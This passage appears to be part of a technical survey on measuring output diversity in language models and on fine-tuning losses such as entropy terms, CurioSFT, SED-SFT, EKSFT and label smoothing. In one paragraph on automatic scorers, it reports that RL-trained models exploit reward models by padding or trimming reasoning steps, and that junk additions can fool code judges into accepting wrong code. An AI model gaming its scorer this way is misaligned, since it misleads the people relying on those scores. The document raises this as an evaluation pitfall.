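Majority voting needs no reward model. It picks the most common final answer, so its accuracy depends on how the model's errors are distributed. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time. If the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong answers, a vote over many samples will almost certainly be right. If the 60% all goes to one wrong answer, the vote will almost certainly be wrong. Pass@k is the same in both cases. *AGPO* (2026) prefers pass@k as a measure of what a model can solve because best-of-N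 and voting may overlook correct solutions among the samples. Best-of-N and voting better measure what a user without a verifier would get.

### Measuring the differences between answers

As *LUMOS* (2026) notes, pass@k doesn't account for how varied the correct solutions are. The loss of variety that Dang and colleagues reported on GSM8K rests on three direct measures:

- the number of distinct final answers, divided by the number of samples
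- the number of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations, also divided by the number of samples, where a program extracts steps such as 5 + 3 = 8
- the average cosine similarity between text embeddings of the solutions, where higher similarity means less variety

The number of distinct final answers is a poor target on problems with one correct answer, because it falls as a model becomes more accurate. Operation sequences are closer to what people mean by a different method, but they work only where the steps are simple arithmetic, and two solutions count as different even if they do the same independent steps in a different order. Both measures also depend on the number of samples. For example, five distinct answers are 31% of 16 samples but 5% of 100.

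Average embedding similarity can be hard to interpret because all solutions to the same problem share a topic and much of their vocabulary. A change of method may barely affect the score, while an off-topic answer lowers it much more. *GENIE* (2026) criticises such overall measures for not showing which part of an answer is new. It instead extracts task-specific features, in the form of questions and answers, and measures how unusual a response is on each. It also warns that models that follow instructions poorly can appear more diverse despite lower quality, which matters when comparing an SFT model with its base model.

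Self-BLEU measures how many of each answer's short word sequences also appear in the other answers, then averages over all the answers. "One Spanish-speaking country is Peru" and "One Spanish-speaking country is Chile" overlap heavily, although the answers are different. "Peru" and "You could say the country whose capital is Lima" share no words but give the same answer. Overlap is also unreliable for code, where Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that incorrect programs often had more overlap with a reference solution than correct ones did.

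*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names therefore doesn't count as different. The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, ranging from a request to roll an imaginary 20-sided die to questions that real users asked ChatGPT. To automate the judgement, the team labelled 1,000 pairs of answers and trained a small language model on them. The model agreed with human labels better than standard text-similarity scores such as BLEU did.

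This classifier sorts ten samples per prompt into groups of equivalent answers, and the number of groups is the model's "distinct" score. A second score, utility, combines variety with quality:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{10} n_i\, u_i\, p^{\,i-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{10} p^{\,i-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$, scored from 1 to 10 by a reward model, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The patience $p$, which is 0.8, is the probability that the user asks for another answer after seeing one. Ten copies of a perfect answer score 2.2, less than the 3.0 for ten different answers of quality 3. Whether this is the right trade-off between quality and variety depends on the prompt, and the benchmark does not address how much variety users want.

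The two scores can rank models differently. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave 6.7 distinct answers in ten, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave only 3.2. But the larger model had the higher utility, 3.4 against 2.8. Plotting the two scores together helps show whether extra variety lowers quality. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) does this for blends of a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

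NoveltyBench's classifier is its weakest part. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with human labels 79% of the time according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix. Errors build up because the program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group. If the classifier mistook different answers for equivalent ones 20% of the time, an answer unlike any of five existing groups would have a 33% chance of starting a new one. The benchmark could therefore underestimate the diversity of the most varied models.

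### Where comparisons go wrong

A new loss that only flattens the token probabilities will improve pass@k at a fixed temperature, but raising the ordinary model's temperature might do the same. The best temperature also depends on $k$. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A fair comparison therefore requires tuning the temperature for each model and each $k$, on problems outside the test set.

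Tuning the sampler can recover only part of a model's achievable pass@k. Dang and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.8 to 1.8 with several rules for excluding low-probability tokens. On GSM8K, the best pass@4 was about 67% with every rule. Submitting the model's four most probable distinct final answers would have solved 83% of the problems, which means that many of the sampled attempts repeated the same answers.

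Answer length can distort almost every measure in this section. Suppose two samples have a 1% chance of diverging at each token. Two 10-token answers will be identical 90% of the time and two 200-token answers only 13% of the time, although the variety per token is the same. Longer answers also use more compute for the same $k$, and a length limit may cut them off before they reach a result.

Automatic scorers can also respond to length and padding. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), other studies have found that models trained by reinforcement learning on maths often exploit reward models by adding unnecessary steps, or by writing very few, without becoming more accurate. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that meaningless additions to incorrect code could lead a language-model judge to classify it as correct. If a new loss changes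 answer length, a higher reward score may partly reflect the scorer's bias. A second scorer with different biases, or human ratings of a small sample, would help detect this.

Guessing is more likely to succeed when $k$ is large. Chen, Raventós and colleagues also tested their direct-answer model on AIME 2024, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing provides a baseline for these results.

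| | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After epoch 1 | 0.2% | 3.4% | 30.5% | 80.5% |
| After epoch 4 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 15.2% | 35.8% |
| Uniform random guessing | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% | 98% |

The score of 80.5% is worse than chance. The fall to 35.8% shows that the model's answers became more concentrated, but gives little evidence of whether the model lost any ability to solve the problems. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the team's results on MATH, because the model answered without writing out its reasoning and many MATH answers are small whole numbers.

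*Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values of $k$ between 2 and 32 for this reason. Capping $k$ isn't enough for multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among five options succeeds at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removed all such questions from a visual maths benchmark before computing pass@k. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) discusses a further weakness, which is that checking only the final answer cannot distinguish a derivation from a guess. Verifying every step with a proof checker mostly removes these problems and makes large values of $k$ much easier to interpret.

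Two models can be hard to compare when their pass@1 differs. The more accurate model can have a higher pass@k without being more varied, and it will have fewer distinct answers because it makes fewer mistakes. One solution is to plot pass@k against pass@1 for several checkpoints of each method, as Dang and colleagues did, and compare checkpoints with similar pass@1. Another is to measure variety only among correct answers, as *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) does. This second comparison should use only problems that both models solve at least twice, with the same number of correct answers from each model. Otherwise the more accurate model contributes answers to harder problems, which may be solvable by more or fewer methods.

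Measuring token entropy is not a substitute for repeated sampling. Wang and colleagues found that adding an entropy term to SFT raised token entropy without improving pass@32.

### Using reinforcement learning as a test

To test directly whether a more diverse model helps later reinforcement learning, researchers can run the same training from each SFT checkpoint and compare the final scores. Dang and colleagues did this for early, late and averaged checkpoints with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They used new rephrased problems and rewarded correct final answers.

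The two-problem example shows why GRPO's results depend on the starting model. A group whose answers are all right or all wrong gives GRPO no training signal. Model A produces only such groups, so it can never improve. With eight answers per group, Model B has a 57% chance on each problem of producing a group with both right and wrong answers, and training on each such group raises the probability of the correct answer.

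Ordinary SFT scores are a poor substitute for repeated sampling. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with SFT followed by GRPO. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the final score. Pass@k at large $k$ and the loss on held-out reasoning examples predicted the final score better. Large-$k$ scores therefore seem to be informative even though luck affects them, which is a reason not to cap $k$ at 32 in every study.

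Reinforcement learning in this test has to run long enough, because the model that improves fastest at the start may not finish first. A better final score doesn't prove that diversity was the cause, since a new loss might also reduce overfitting. Measuring diversity throughout the run can help separate these explanations. *E3-TIR* (2026) tracked entropy at each step and counted clusters of similar reasoning in the embedded samples. If two runs differ in their final scores but not in these measures, diversity is less likely to explain the difference.

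### A minimal protocol

A fair test of a new loss would need at least the following steps.

1. Fine-tune the same base model on the same data with cross-entropy and with the new loss. Tune the learning rate equally carefully for both, save a checkpoint after every epoch and repeat with several random seeds. The new loss should also beat an early cross-entropy checkpoint, which costs less to produce.
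2. Choose the sampling temperature separately for each model and each $k$, using validation problems.
3. Draw at least twice as many samples as the largest $k$, use the unbiased estimator and report pass@k from $k=1$ upwards. Leave out multiple-choice questions and show what random guessing would score.
4. Compare checkpoints with similar pass@1, and measure variety among correct answers to the problems that both models solve. Report answer lengths.
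5. Measure distinctness and quality on open-ended prompts, and have people check a sample of the automatic judgements.
6. Sample repeatedly on prompts where answers should not vary, such as factual questions, fixed formats and requests that the model should refuse. Count how often at least one answer fails.
7. If the aim is to help later training, run the same reinforcement learning from each model, with several seeds, until the scores level off.

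## Adding an entropy term to the loss

The most direct way to keep a model's token distributions from narrowing is to reward entropy in the loss. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, borrowed the idea from reinforcement learning, where an entropy bonus stops an agent from settling too early on one course of action. If the label has probability $p_i$, the loss at that position becomes

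$$-\log p_i - \lambda H(p)$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the model gains from staying uncertain.

In tests on image classification, speech recognition, translation and next-word prediction, the term produced modest gains. On Penn Treebank, a small corpus for next-word prediction, perplexity (the effective number of words the model is choosing among) fell from 78.4 to 74.7. In translation, the term helped only in models trained without dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

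These scores are all computed without sampling freely from the model. A classifier reports its top class, a translation system searches for a high-probability sentence, and perplexity is measured on text that people wrote. A little probability on absurd words barely affects such scores, but it does much more harm when a language model writes hundreds of tokens by sampling.

### A pull towards the uniform distribution

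Let $u$ be the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/V$. Then

$$D(p\,\|\,u) = \sum_j p_j \log \frac{p_j}{1/V} = \log V - H(p)$$

Since $\log V$ is fixed, rewarding entropy is the same as penalising the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Label smoothing also pulls the model towards the uniform distribution, but with the two arguments of the divergence swapped. Under the uniform distribution, "I like" is as likely to continue with a fragment of computer code as with "tea".

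The effect on individual logits follows from a derivative that Pereyra and colleagues give. Combined with cross-entropy, the change to the logit of a token $j$ other than the label is

$$\Delta z_j = -\eta\, p_j\,\bigl[\,1 - \lambda\,(-\log p_j - H)\,\bigr]$$

The 1 in the brackets is the usual downward push from cross-entropy on the token's logit. The rest of the expression in the brackets is the share of that push canceled by the entropy term, which grows as the token becomes less likely. The table gives this share at a position with an entropy of 0.5 nats. When the share exceeds 100%, the token's logit rises.

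| Token | Probability | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.08 | Weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good alternative | 0.05 | 12% | 20% | 25% |
| A rare but sensible one | 0.0001 | 44% | 70% | 87% |
| Nonsense | 0.0000001 | 78% | 125% | 156% |

The entropy term gives the least protection to the alternatives most worth keeping. Li and colleagues make the same point using derivatives with respect to probabilities. As a token's probability approaches zero, the entropy term's gradient grows without limit, while the cross-entropy gradient can stay bounded.

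This fits poorly with the reason Pereyra and colleagues gave for regularising outputs. They wrote that, for a picture of a BMW, a network that gives "Audi" a probability of $10^{-3}$ and "carrot" $10^{-9}$ is better than one that reverses these probabilities. But for an example with one label, their loss is lowest when the network gives "Audi" and "carrot" the same probability.

### Why the weight is hard to set

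With a single label, the optimum can be worked out exactly. All the other tokens share the leftover probability equally, and setting the derivatives to zero gives the ratio between any one of them, $q$, and the label, $p$:

$$\frac{q}{p} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\lambda p}\right)$$

At a weight of 0.05 this ratio is about two in a billion, but the leftover probability is summed over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The table below shows the solutions of the equation for several weights. The last column gives the chance that a 200-token answer contains at least one token from the leftover probability, assuming every position is at this optimum.

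| Weight | Probability of all other tokens | Entropy (nats) | Answers with a stray token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | effectively 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 0.006 | 5% |
| 0.06 | 0.7% | 0.12 | 73% |
| 0.08 | 10% | 1.5 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 3.2 | over 99.9% |

When the leftover probability is small, it is roughly $V e^{-1/\lambda}$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.06 multiplies it by 25. The entropy term goes from negligible to dominant around $\lambda = 1/\log V$, which is 0.085 for this vocabulary.

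The size of the vocabulary is also why much larger weights worked for image classifiers. Pereyra and colleagues found a weight of 0.1 best on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes. At the optimum, that weight puts only 0.04% of the probability on classes other than the label, compared with 23% on other tokens when the vocabulary has 128,000. On handwritten digits the best weight was 1.0, which puts more than half of the probability on wrong digits at the optimum. The classifier's answer doesn't change, because the right digit gets 48% and each wrong one only 6%.

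These are calculations, not measurements, and fine-tuning stops well before any such optimum. Many positions also have more than one good continuation. But the steepness matches what Wang and colleagues saw when they added the entropy term to supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Low weights barely raised the entropy, but at 0.08 and above they observed an "entropy explosion", in which some token distributions became nearly uniform and training grew unstable.

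### What happens in practice

Wang and colleagues found no reliable improvement even with an entropy weight of 0.06, which looked reasonable. Compared with ordinary SFT, average entropy rose from 0.31 to 0.36 nats, but pass@32 did not improve, and average accuracy on maths benchmarks fell from 48.5% to 48.1%.

Their sampling settings may explain this. They evaluated at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p set to 0.95, which removes most of the tail. At the calculated optimum for a weight of 0.08, a temperature of 0.6 alone shrinks the leftover probability from 10% to about 0.001%. If the term mostly adds entropy in the tail, and the sampler then discards the tail, the extra entropy can't produce new solutions.

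The term may also have damaged the model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on three sets of questions unlike the maths training data: GPQA-Diamond, the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro and the school science test ARC-Challenge. Average accuracy was 51.3% after ordinary SFT and 50.4% with the entropy term. This gap is small, but the gap on MMLU-Pro was 1.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance because MMLU-Pro is the largest of the three sets.

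Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback with an entropy term and sampled from it directly, without removing the tail of unlikely tokens. One answer about Atlantis contains fragments such as "éhoFLICT" and "_calendar" inside otherwise grammatical sentences. Models trained with cross-entropy or GEM described the legendary city, but the entropy-trained model wrote "Atlantis Documentary" and then described a film. A single unlikely word seems to have redirected the whole answer. When asked for a single-digit number, the entropy-trained model also gave more probability to nonsense tokens than the other two did.

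Li and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.1. By the calculation above, the two smaller weights have almost no effect and 0.1 is too strong, so their choice makes the method look worse than it needs to. Wang and colleagues tried weights between 0.01 and 0.1, and none improved pass@32. The objection that Klypa and Cherednichenko also raise, that an entropy term, unlike GEM, flattens the distribution uniformly, therefore still applies when the weight is better chosen.

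### Choosing where to add entropy

Only some tokens in a worked solution should vary. After "7 × 8 =", only "56" is correct, but a new sentence could begin a check of the result, a different method or the next step. Wang and colleagues observe that low-entropy tokens are often names and numbers, while connecting words such as "wait" tend to have high entropy. The plain entropy term raised entropy in both groups.

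When Wang and colleagues applied the term only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, average accuracy on the three unfamiliar tests rose to 52.3%, a point above ordinary SFT. Pereyra and colleagues had proposed the opposite selection, applying the penalty only where entropy fell below a threshold. That would have concentrated the penalty on the names and numbers that Wang and colleagues wanted to protect.

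An entropy term restricted to certain positions still pushes the distribution at those positions towards uniform, so nonsense tokens still gain more probability than good alternatives. A better method has to choose both the positions and the tokens that gain probability.

Entropy also doesn't reliably show where outputs should vary, because it measures the model's uncertainty rather than the number of acceptable continuations. A small model may be very unsure how to complete "The capital of Burkina Faso is", although only one city is correct, and encouraging variety there would keep probability on wrong answers. Conversely, a model that already starts every story the same way has low entropy at the opening, where many continuations would be acceptable, so a method that selects high-entropy positions will not encourage variety there.

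### CurioSFT: learning from a warmer copy

Wang and colleagues' own method, CurioSFT, replaces the uniform distribution with a flatter version of the model's own output distribution. A second copy of the model, called the teacher, processes each demonstration alongside the copy being trained.

1. The teacher computes its token probabilities and their entropy $H_t$.
2. A formula sets how much entropy to add:
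$$\Delta_t = 0.5 \times \text{sigmoid}\bigl(2\,(H_t - 1.2)\bigr)$$
The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A position where the teacher is certain gets about 0.04 nats, one at 1.2 nats gets 0.25, and one at 3 nats gets 0.49.
3. A binary search finds the temperature, between 1.1 and 1.5, that raises the teacher's entropy by this amount. To save time it uses only the 512 most probable tokens.
4. The loss adds to cross-entropy half the squared difference between the log-probabilities that the model and the warmed teacher give to a token.
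5. Every five steps, the teacher's weights move towards the model's.

The four-country example has an entropy of 0.95 nats, to which the formula adds 0.19. The search finds a temperature of about 1.44, which changes the probabilities as follows.

| | Mexico | Spain | Peru | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Warmed teacher | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

Wang and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with at least the required extra entropy, the temperature-scaled one is closest in KL divergence to the teacher's original distribution.

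However, a higher temperature also makes the tokens in the tail more likely. Suppose each of 128,000 nonsense tokens is a billion times less likely than the top token. Together they have 0.013% of the top token's probability, which rises to 7% at a temperature of 1.44. A search that looks only at the top 512 tokens would miss this. How much it matters depends on how thin a real model's tail is, and capping the temperature at 1.5 helps limit the effect.

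The published formula for step 4 also leaves the token undefined. If it is the demonstrated token, the usual choice when a loss of this form estimates a KL divergence from one sample, then CurioSFT never pushes any alternative up individually. It only rescales the cross-entropy update, by a factor of

$$1 - \log\frac{p_{\text{model}}}{p_{\text{teacher}}}$$

In the example, a demonstration of "Mexico" would produce 81% of the normal update, and a demonstration of "Chile" 173%. Updates would be larger than normal for demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability, and smaller for those to which it assigns high probability.

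How quickly the teacher changes is also unclear. Wang and colleagues describe a slow-changing teacher with a decay factor of 0.99, but their printed rule replaces 99% of the teacher's weights at each update, which would make the teacher little more than the model from a few steps earlier. Under the usual convention, each update would replace 1%. Their run of three epochs over 46,000 problems, in batches of 256, allows about 108 teacher updates. At 1% per update, the original model would still account for a third of the teacher's weights at the end, and the method would partly work by holding the model near its starting point.

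Two ablations suggest that the teacher's design affects accuracy. Giving every token the same temperature of 1.3 lowered average accuracy on the unfamiliar tests from 54.2% to 52.2%, which supports adapting the temperature to the position. Using the current model as its own teacher lowered average accuracy to 53.0%.

The separate teacher accounts for most of the training time that CurioSFT adds. On eight H800 processors, a training step took 43.2 seconds with cross-entropy, 44.6 with a plain entropy term and 53.9 with CurioSFT, an increase of 25% over cross-entropy. CurioSFT without the separate teacher took 45.5 seconds.

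Wang and colleagues present CurioSFT as easier to tune than an entropy term. They varied the sigmoid's midpoint, normally 1.2 nats, from 0.4 to 1.4 and found gains over ordinary SFT throughout. The midpoint is therefore much easier to set than the weight on an entropy term, which goes from useless to destructive between 0.05 and 0.08. But the sweep covers only the midpoint, and the method also has a maximum entropy increase, a slope, two temperature limits, a loss weight (set to 1) and two settings for the teacher.

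### SED-SFT: slowing down at uncertain positions

Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, use a simpler term that needs no second model. At selected positions, they add

$$\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

to the cross-entropy loss, where $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated token. They chose one half because that is where entropy peaks in a choice between two options.

The method selects positions by adding up the probabilities of the $k$ most likely tokens, with $k = 2$ in the main setting. The entropy term applies only where this sum falls below a threshold. If two tokens already cover nearly all the probability, there is little to explore, and the position gets plain cross-entropy. The threshold is set on a sample of training data so that 70% of positions are left out. Using two tokens instead of one keeps the method from treating a near-even choice between two words as wide open.

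Chen and colleagues describe the term as pushing $p$ towards one half, but at the weight of 1 that they use throughout, it never wins against cross-entropy. Raising the label's logit increases $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$, so the combined pull on that logit is

$$(1-p) - 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)p(1-p) = (2p+1)(1-p)^2$$

This is positive for every $p$ below 1. As with cross-entropy, the optimum is still a model that gives the demonstrated token all the probability, but training approaches it at a different speed.

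| Probability of the label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull with the SED-SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |

When the model gives the demonstration a probability below one half, it learns slightly faster than under cross-entropy. Above one half it learns more slowly, and at 0.99 the pull toward the demonstration is 34 times weaker. Because fine-tuning runs for a limited number of steps, this slowdown can preserve a good deal of diversity even though the optimum is unchanged.

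A weight of 1 is the largest for which this holds. At a weight of 2, the pull would reverse once the label's probability reached 0.81, and the model would settle there.

The term also scales the push on every other token by the same factor, $(1-p)(2p+1)$. It therefore avoids the plain entropy term's main fault, a tendency to raise the probability of tail tokens, but it does not specifically protect good alternatives either.

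The selection rule weakens the restraint further if it uses the current model's probabilities, as the definition implies. With a threshold of 0.95, for example, a position stops qualifying as soon as the label alone reaches that probability. The restraint is then removed at the point where it would have been strongest, and the full cross-entropy pull returns.

Diversity increased in Chen and colleagues' experiments. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Self-BLEU overlap between answers to AIME problems was 35.6, compared with 43.1 after ordinary SFT. The evidence on how to select positions is less convincing. They fine-tuned the model with several settings, ran the same reinforcement learning from each and averaged the scores on eight maths benchmarks. Cross-entropy scored 35.7. Applying the entropy term everywhere scored 35.1, while leaving out 20% of positions scored 34.2, 50% scored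 35.7, 70% scored 37.7 and 80% scored 35.7. At the 70% setting, the score was 34.7 with $k=1$ and 36.9 with $k=3$. Only two of these settings clearly beat cross-entropy, and the neighbouring values of 50% and 80% show no gain. Without repeated runs, it is hard to tell whether the peak at 70% is a narrow optimum or due to chance.

### Removing the label where the model is unsure

CurioSFT and SED-SFT both keep some cross-entropy at every position. EKSFT, introduced by Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, removes it entirely at selected positions. It ranks the tokens in each batch by entropy and, separately, by the model's KL divergence from the base model. It then selects every token in the top 20% of either ranking. These two groups overlap considerably, so together they cover about 27% of tokens.

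At tokens where the model is uncertain, the loss excludes the demonstrated answer. It instead rewards entropy and penalises distance from the base model, each with a weight of 0.05. At all other tokens, the loss is plain cross-entropy. Liu and colleagues argue that uncertain positions produce the largest cross-entropy gradients, so they dominate training on small datasets and sharpen the model's output distribution the most. However, the demonstrations may also be most useful for training at those positions.

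With equal weights, the two added terms have a simple joint optimum. Minimising

$$D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) - H(p)$$

gives probabilities proportional to $\sqrt{p_{\text{base}}}$, which is the base model at a temperature of 2. EKSFT thus arrives at almost the same idea as CurioSFT, a warmed copy of an existing model, but at a higher temperature and with no label to oppose it. A model that actually reached this target would write badly, since a temperature of 2 puts far too much probability in the tail. The small weights and short training presumably keep it well away.

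Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether selecting tokens helps. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 3,000 maths problems and compared EKSFT with a version that applied the same entropy and KL terms to every token and kept cross-entropy throughout. They also tested EKSFT with parts removed. The table shows their results, averaged over four competition benchmarks.

| Training | 4B pass@1 | 4B pass@32 | 8B pass@1 | 8B pass@32 |
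|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 41.0 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| Both terms on all tokens | 39.2 | 63.6 | 40.5 | 66.2 |
| EKSFT | 41.7 | 68.4 | 43.1 | 71.8 |
| EKSFT without the entropy term | 39.6 | 60.9 | 40.8 | 64.5 |
| EKSFT without the KL term | 38.6 | 65.0 | 40.2 | 66.7 |
| EKSFT without either term | 39.4 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 67.0 |

Applying the terms everywhere did not help consistently, which agrees with Wang and colleagues. EKSFT had a higher pass@32 than that version on all four benchmarks for both models. Removing the entropy term lowered pass@32 by 7 points, so it seems to help here, unlike in the plain method.

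EKSFT's advantage over ordinary SFT is less certain. The benchmarks have 173 problems in all, and Liu and colleagues drew only 32 samples for each, which makes pass@32 noisy. EKSFT solved eight more problems than ordinary SFT with the smaller model and one more with the larger.

Liu and colleagues also removed cross-entropy from a random 10% of tokens and applied the same two terms there. Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME fell to 35.0%, from 45.7% with EKSFT, a surprisingly large drop given that 90% of the training signal remained. One explanation is that random selection mostly picks tokens with one right continuation, where nothing counteracts the flattening once cross-entropy is removed. However, both AIME scores for this run are identical to those from a different run, in which EKSFT used the top 40% of each list instead of 20%. The comparison needs to be repeated before it can count as strong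 evidence.

### The case for less entropy

Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, penalise entropy instead of rewarding it. They add the penalty to the cross-entropy loss and report higher accuracy than with cross-entropy alone on maths and coding benchmarks, where a program checks the answer and any correct solution is accepted.

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability a model gives the demonstrated answer. Two models can therefore have the same loss even if one spreads the remaining probability over other correct answers and the other spreads it over wrong ones. The paper's example has three possible answers, of which 1 and 2 are correct and 3 is wrong. A good model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. A worse model gives 5/8 to whichever correct answer appeared in the training data, 1/8 to the other correct answer and 1/4 to the wrong one.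 If each question appears once, the worse model has the lower cross-entropy, 0.47 against 0.69.

The good model has lower entropy than the other model (0.69 nats against 0.90), so an entropy penalty with a weight above about 1.08 makes it the preferred choice in this example. It is also more useful to sample from, because it gives both correct answers an equal chance. The other model's extra entropy comes from a wrong answer.

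Dhanakshirur and colleagues prove a more general result, but it does not strictly cover language models. Their theorem applies to a loss that penalises the number of answers with nonzero probability, or a close approximation to it, with a weight that grows without limit as the data grow. A softmax gives every answer some probability, so that number is the same for every model. In practice they penalise the ordinary entropy of each token's distribution. The proof motivates this penalty but does not justify it.

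An entropy penalty can also remove useful variety. If a model gives two correct methods probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, shifting them to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers its entropy without making it more accurate. A single-attempt accuracy score would not show this loss of variety.

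## Label smoothing

Label smoothing keeps the cross-entropy loss but moves a share $b$ of the target probability from the demonstrated token and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the method in 2015 for image classifiers, and it later became standard in machine translation, usually with $b = 0.1$. In *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020) report that label smoothing with this value raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 35.7 to 36.9 on a small German–English dataset and from 31.1 to 31.3 on a larger one.

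In *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found that label smoothing also has a drawback in image classifiers, because it erases much of the information about which classes resemble each other. An ordinary classifier's logits show that a particular picture of one dog breed looks a little like another breed. Smoothing obscures this by pulling all pictures of a breed into a tight cluster. The classifier remains accurate but becomes a worse teacher for a second network trained on its outputs. Language models also depend on such resemblances, for example when they sample "tea" instead of "coffee".

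### The smoothed target

With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, the target probabilities are

$$q_j = \begin{cases} 1 - b + b/V & \text{for the demonstrated token} \\ b/V & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

As with ordinary cross-entropy, minimising the loss $-\sum_j q_j \log p_j$ minimises the forward KL divergence $D(q\,\|\,p)$. This divergence is zero only when $p = q$, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the target distribution exactly. With $b = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the demonstrated token then has a probability of just over 0.9 and every other token has a probability of 0.00000078.

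If $i$ is the demonstrated token and $u$ the uniform distribution, the loss can also be written as

$$-(1-b)\log p_i + b\,D(u\,\|\,p) + b\log V$$

The entropy bonus instead penalises $D(p\,\|\,u)$, which never exceeds $\log V$, so a model can give a token zero probability and incur only a limited penalty. Under label smoothing, the penalty grows without limit as any token's probability approaches zero. Meister and colleagues consider this a fault, because part of learning a language is learning which words can't come next. In translation models with nearly equal entropy, they found that 54% of words had a probability below about 0.005% after training with an entropy bonus, compared with 38% after label smoothing.

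The logit update has the same form as before, with the smoothed target $q_j$ in place of the label: $\Delta z_j = \eta\,(q_j - p_j)$. The table shows one step with $\eta = 1$ at a position where the model already favours the demonstrated token.

| Token | Probability | Cross-entropy | Smoothing, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.94 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| A good alternative | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
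| A rare but sensible one | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| Nonsense | 0.0000001 | −0.0000001 | +0.0000007 |

Label smoothing hardly changes the gradient on the good alternative's logit, but it lowers the demonstrated token's logit once that token's probability exceeds 0.9. In the example, the two logits fall by similar amounts, so the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities stays nearly constant, whereas cross-entropy widens the gap. The alternative therefore retains probability for a while, although at the optimum it is no more probable than a nonsense token.

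### Sampling from the optimum

A model that reached the optimum at $b = 0.1$ would draw a random token at one position in ten. A 500-token answer sampled without truncation would contain about 50 random tokens. Even at $b = 0.001$, 39% of such answers would contain at least one.

A single random token can also make the text that follows it worse. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) demonstrates this with 5-gram models, which predict each word by counting how often it followed the previous four. With uniform smoothing, these models generate nonsense because one random word creates a context that never occurred in training, and their predictions then come mostly from the smoothing distribution. Neural networks handle unfamiliar contexts better, but the entropy-trained model's answer about Atlantis shows that they can fail too.

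Strict enough truncation hides the problem. At this optimum, top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only the demonstrated token, so the output is no more diverse than after ordinary training. With $p = 0.95$, the sampler must include half the vocabulary to reach its threshold, and about 26 of the 500 tokens are still random. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 works better, because it cuts the total probability of the other tokens from 10% to about one part in ten million.

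This conclusion also holds when each prompt has several demonstrations. If 60% of them continue with "coffee" and 40% with "tea", the smoothed optimum gives the two words 54% and 36% and spreads the remaining 10% across the vocabulary. Removing that 10% and renormalizing restores the 60/40 split that cross-entropy would have produced. At the optimum, smoothing therefore adds only noise, and any useful diversity it adds must come from training that doesn't reach the optimum.

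### Why a trained model may stop short

Fine-tuning is brief, and smoothing raises each nonsense token's logit only slightly per step. Suppose the logits could move freely, with one good alternative and 0.01% of the probability on all the other tokens together. The demonstrated token and the alternative would first settle at about 95% and 5%. Their logits would then fall slowly relative to the rest, and the other tokens would need roughly 90 steps at $\eta = 1$ to reach a combined 1%, whereas SFT usually repeats an example only a few times. However, a real network shares weights between positions, and smoothing raises nonsense tokens at every position, so these tokens could gain probability faster.

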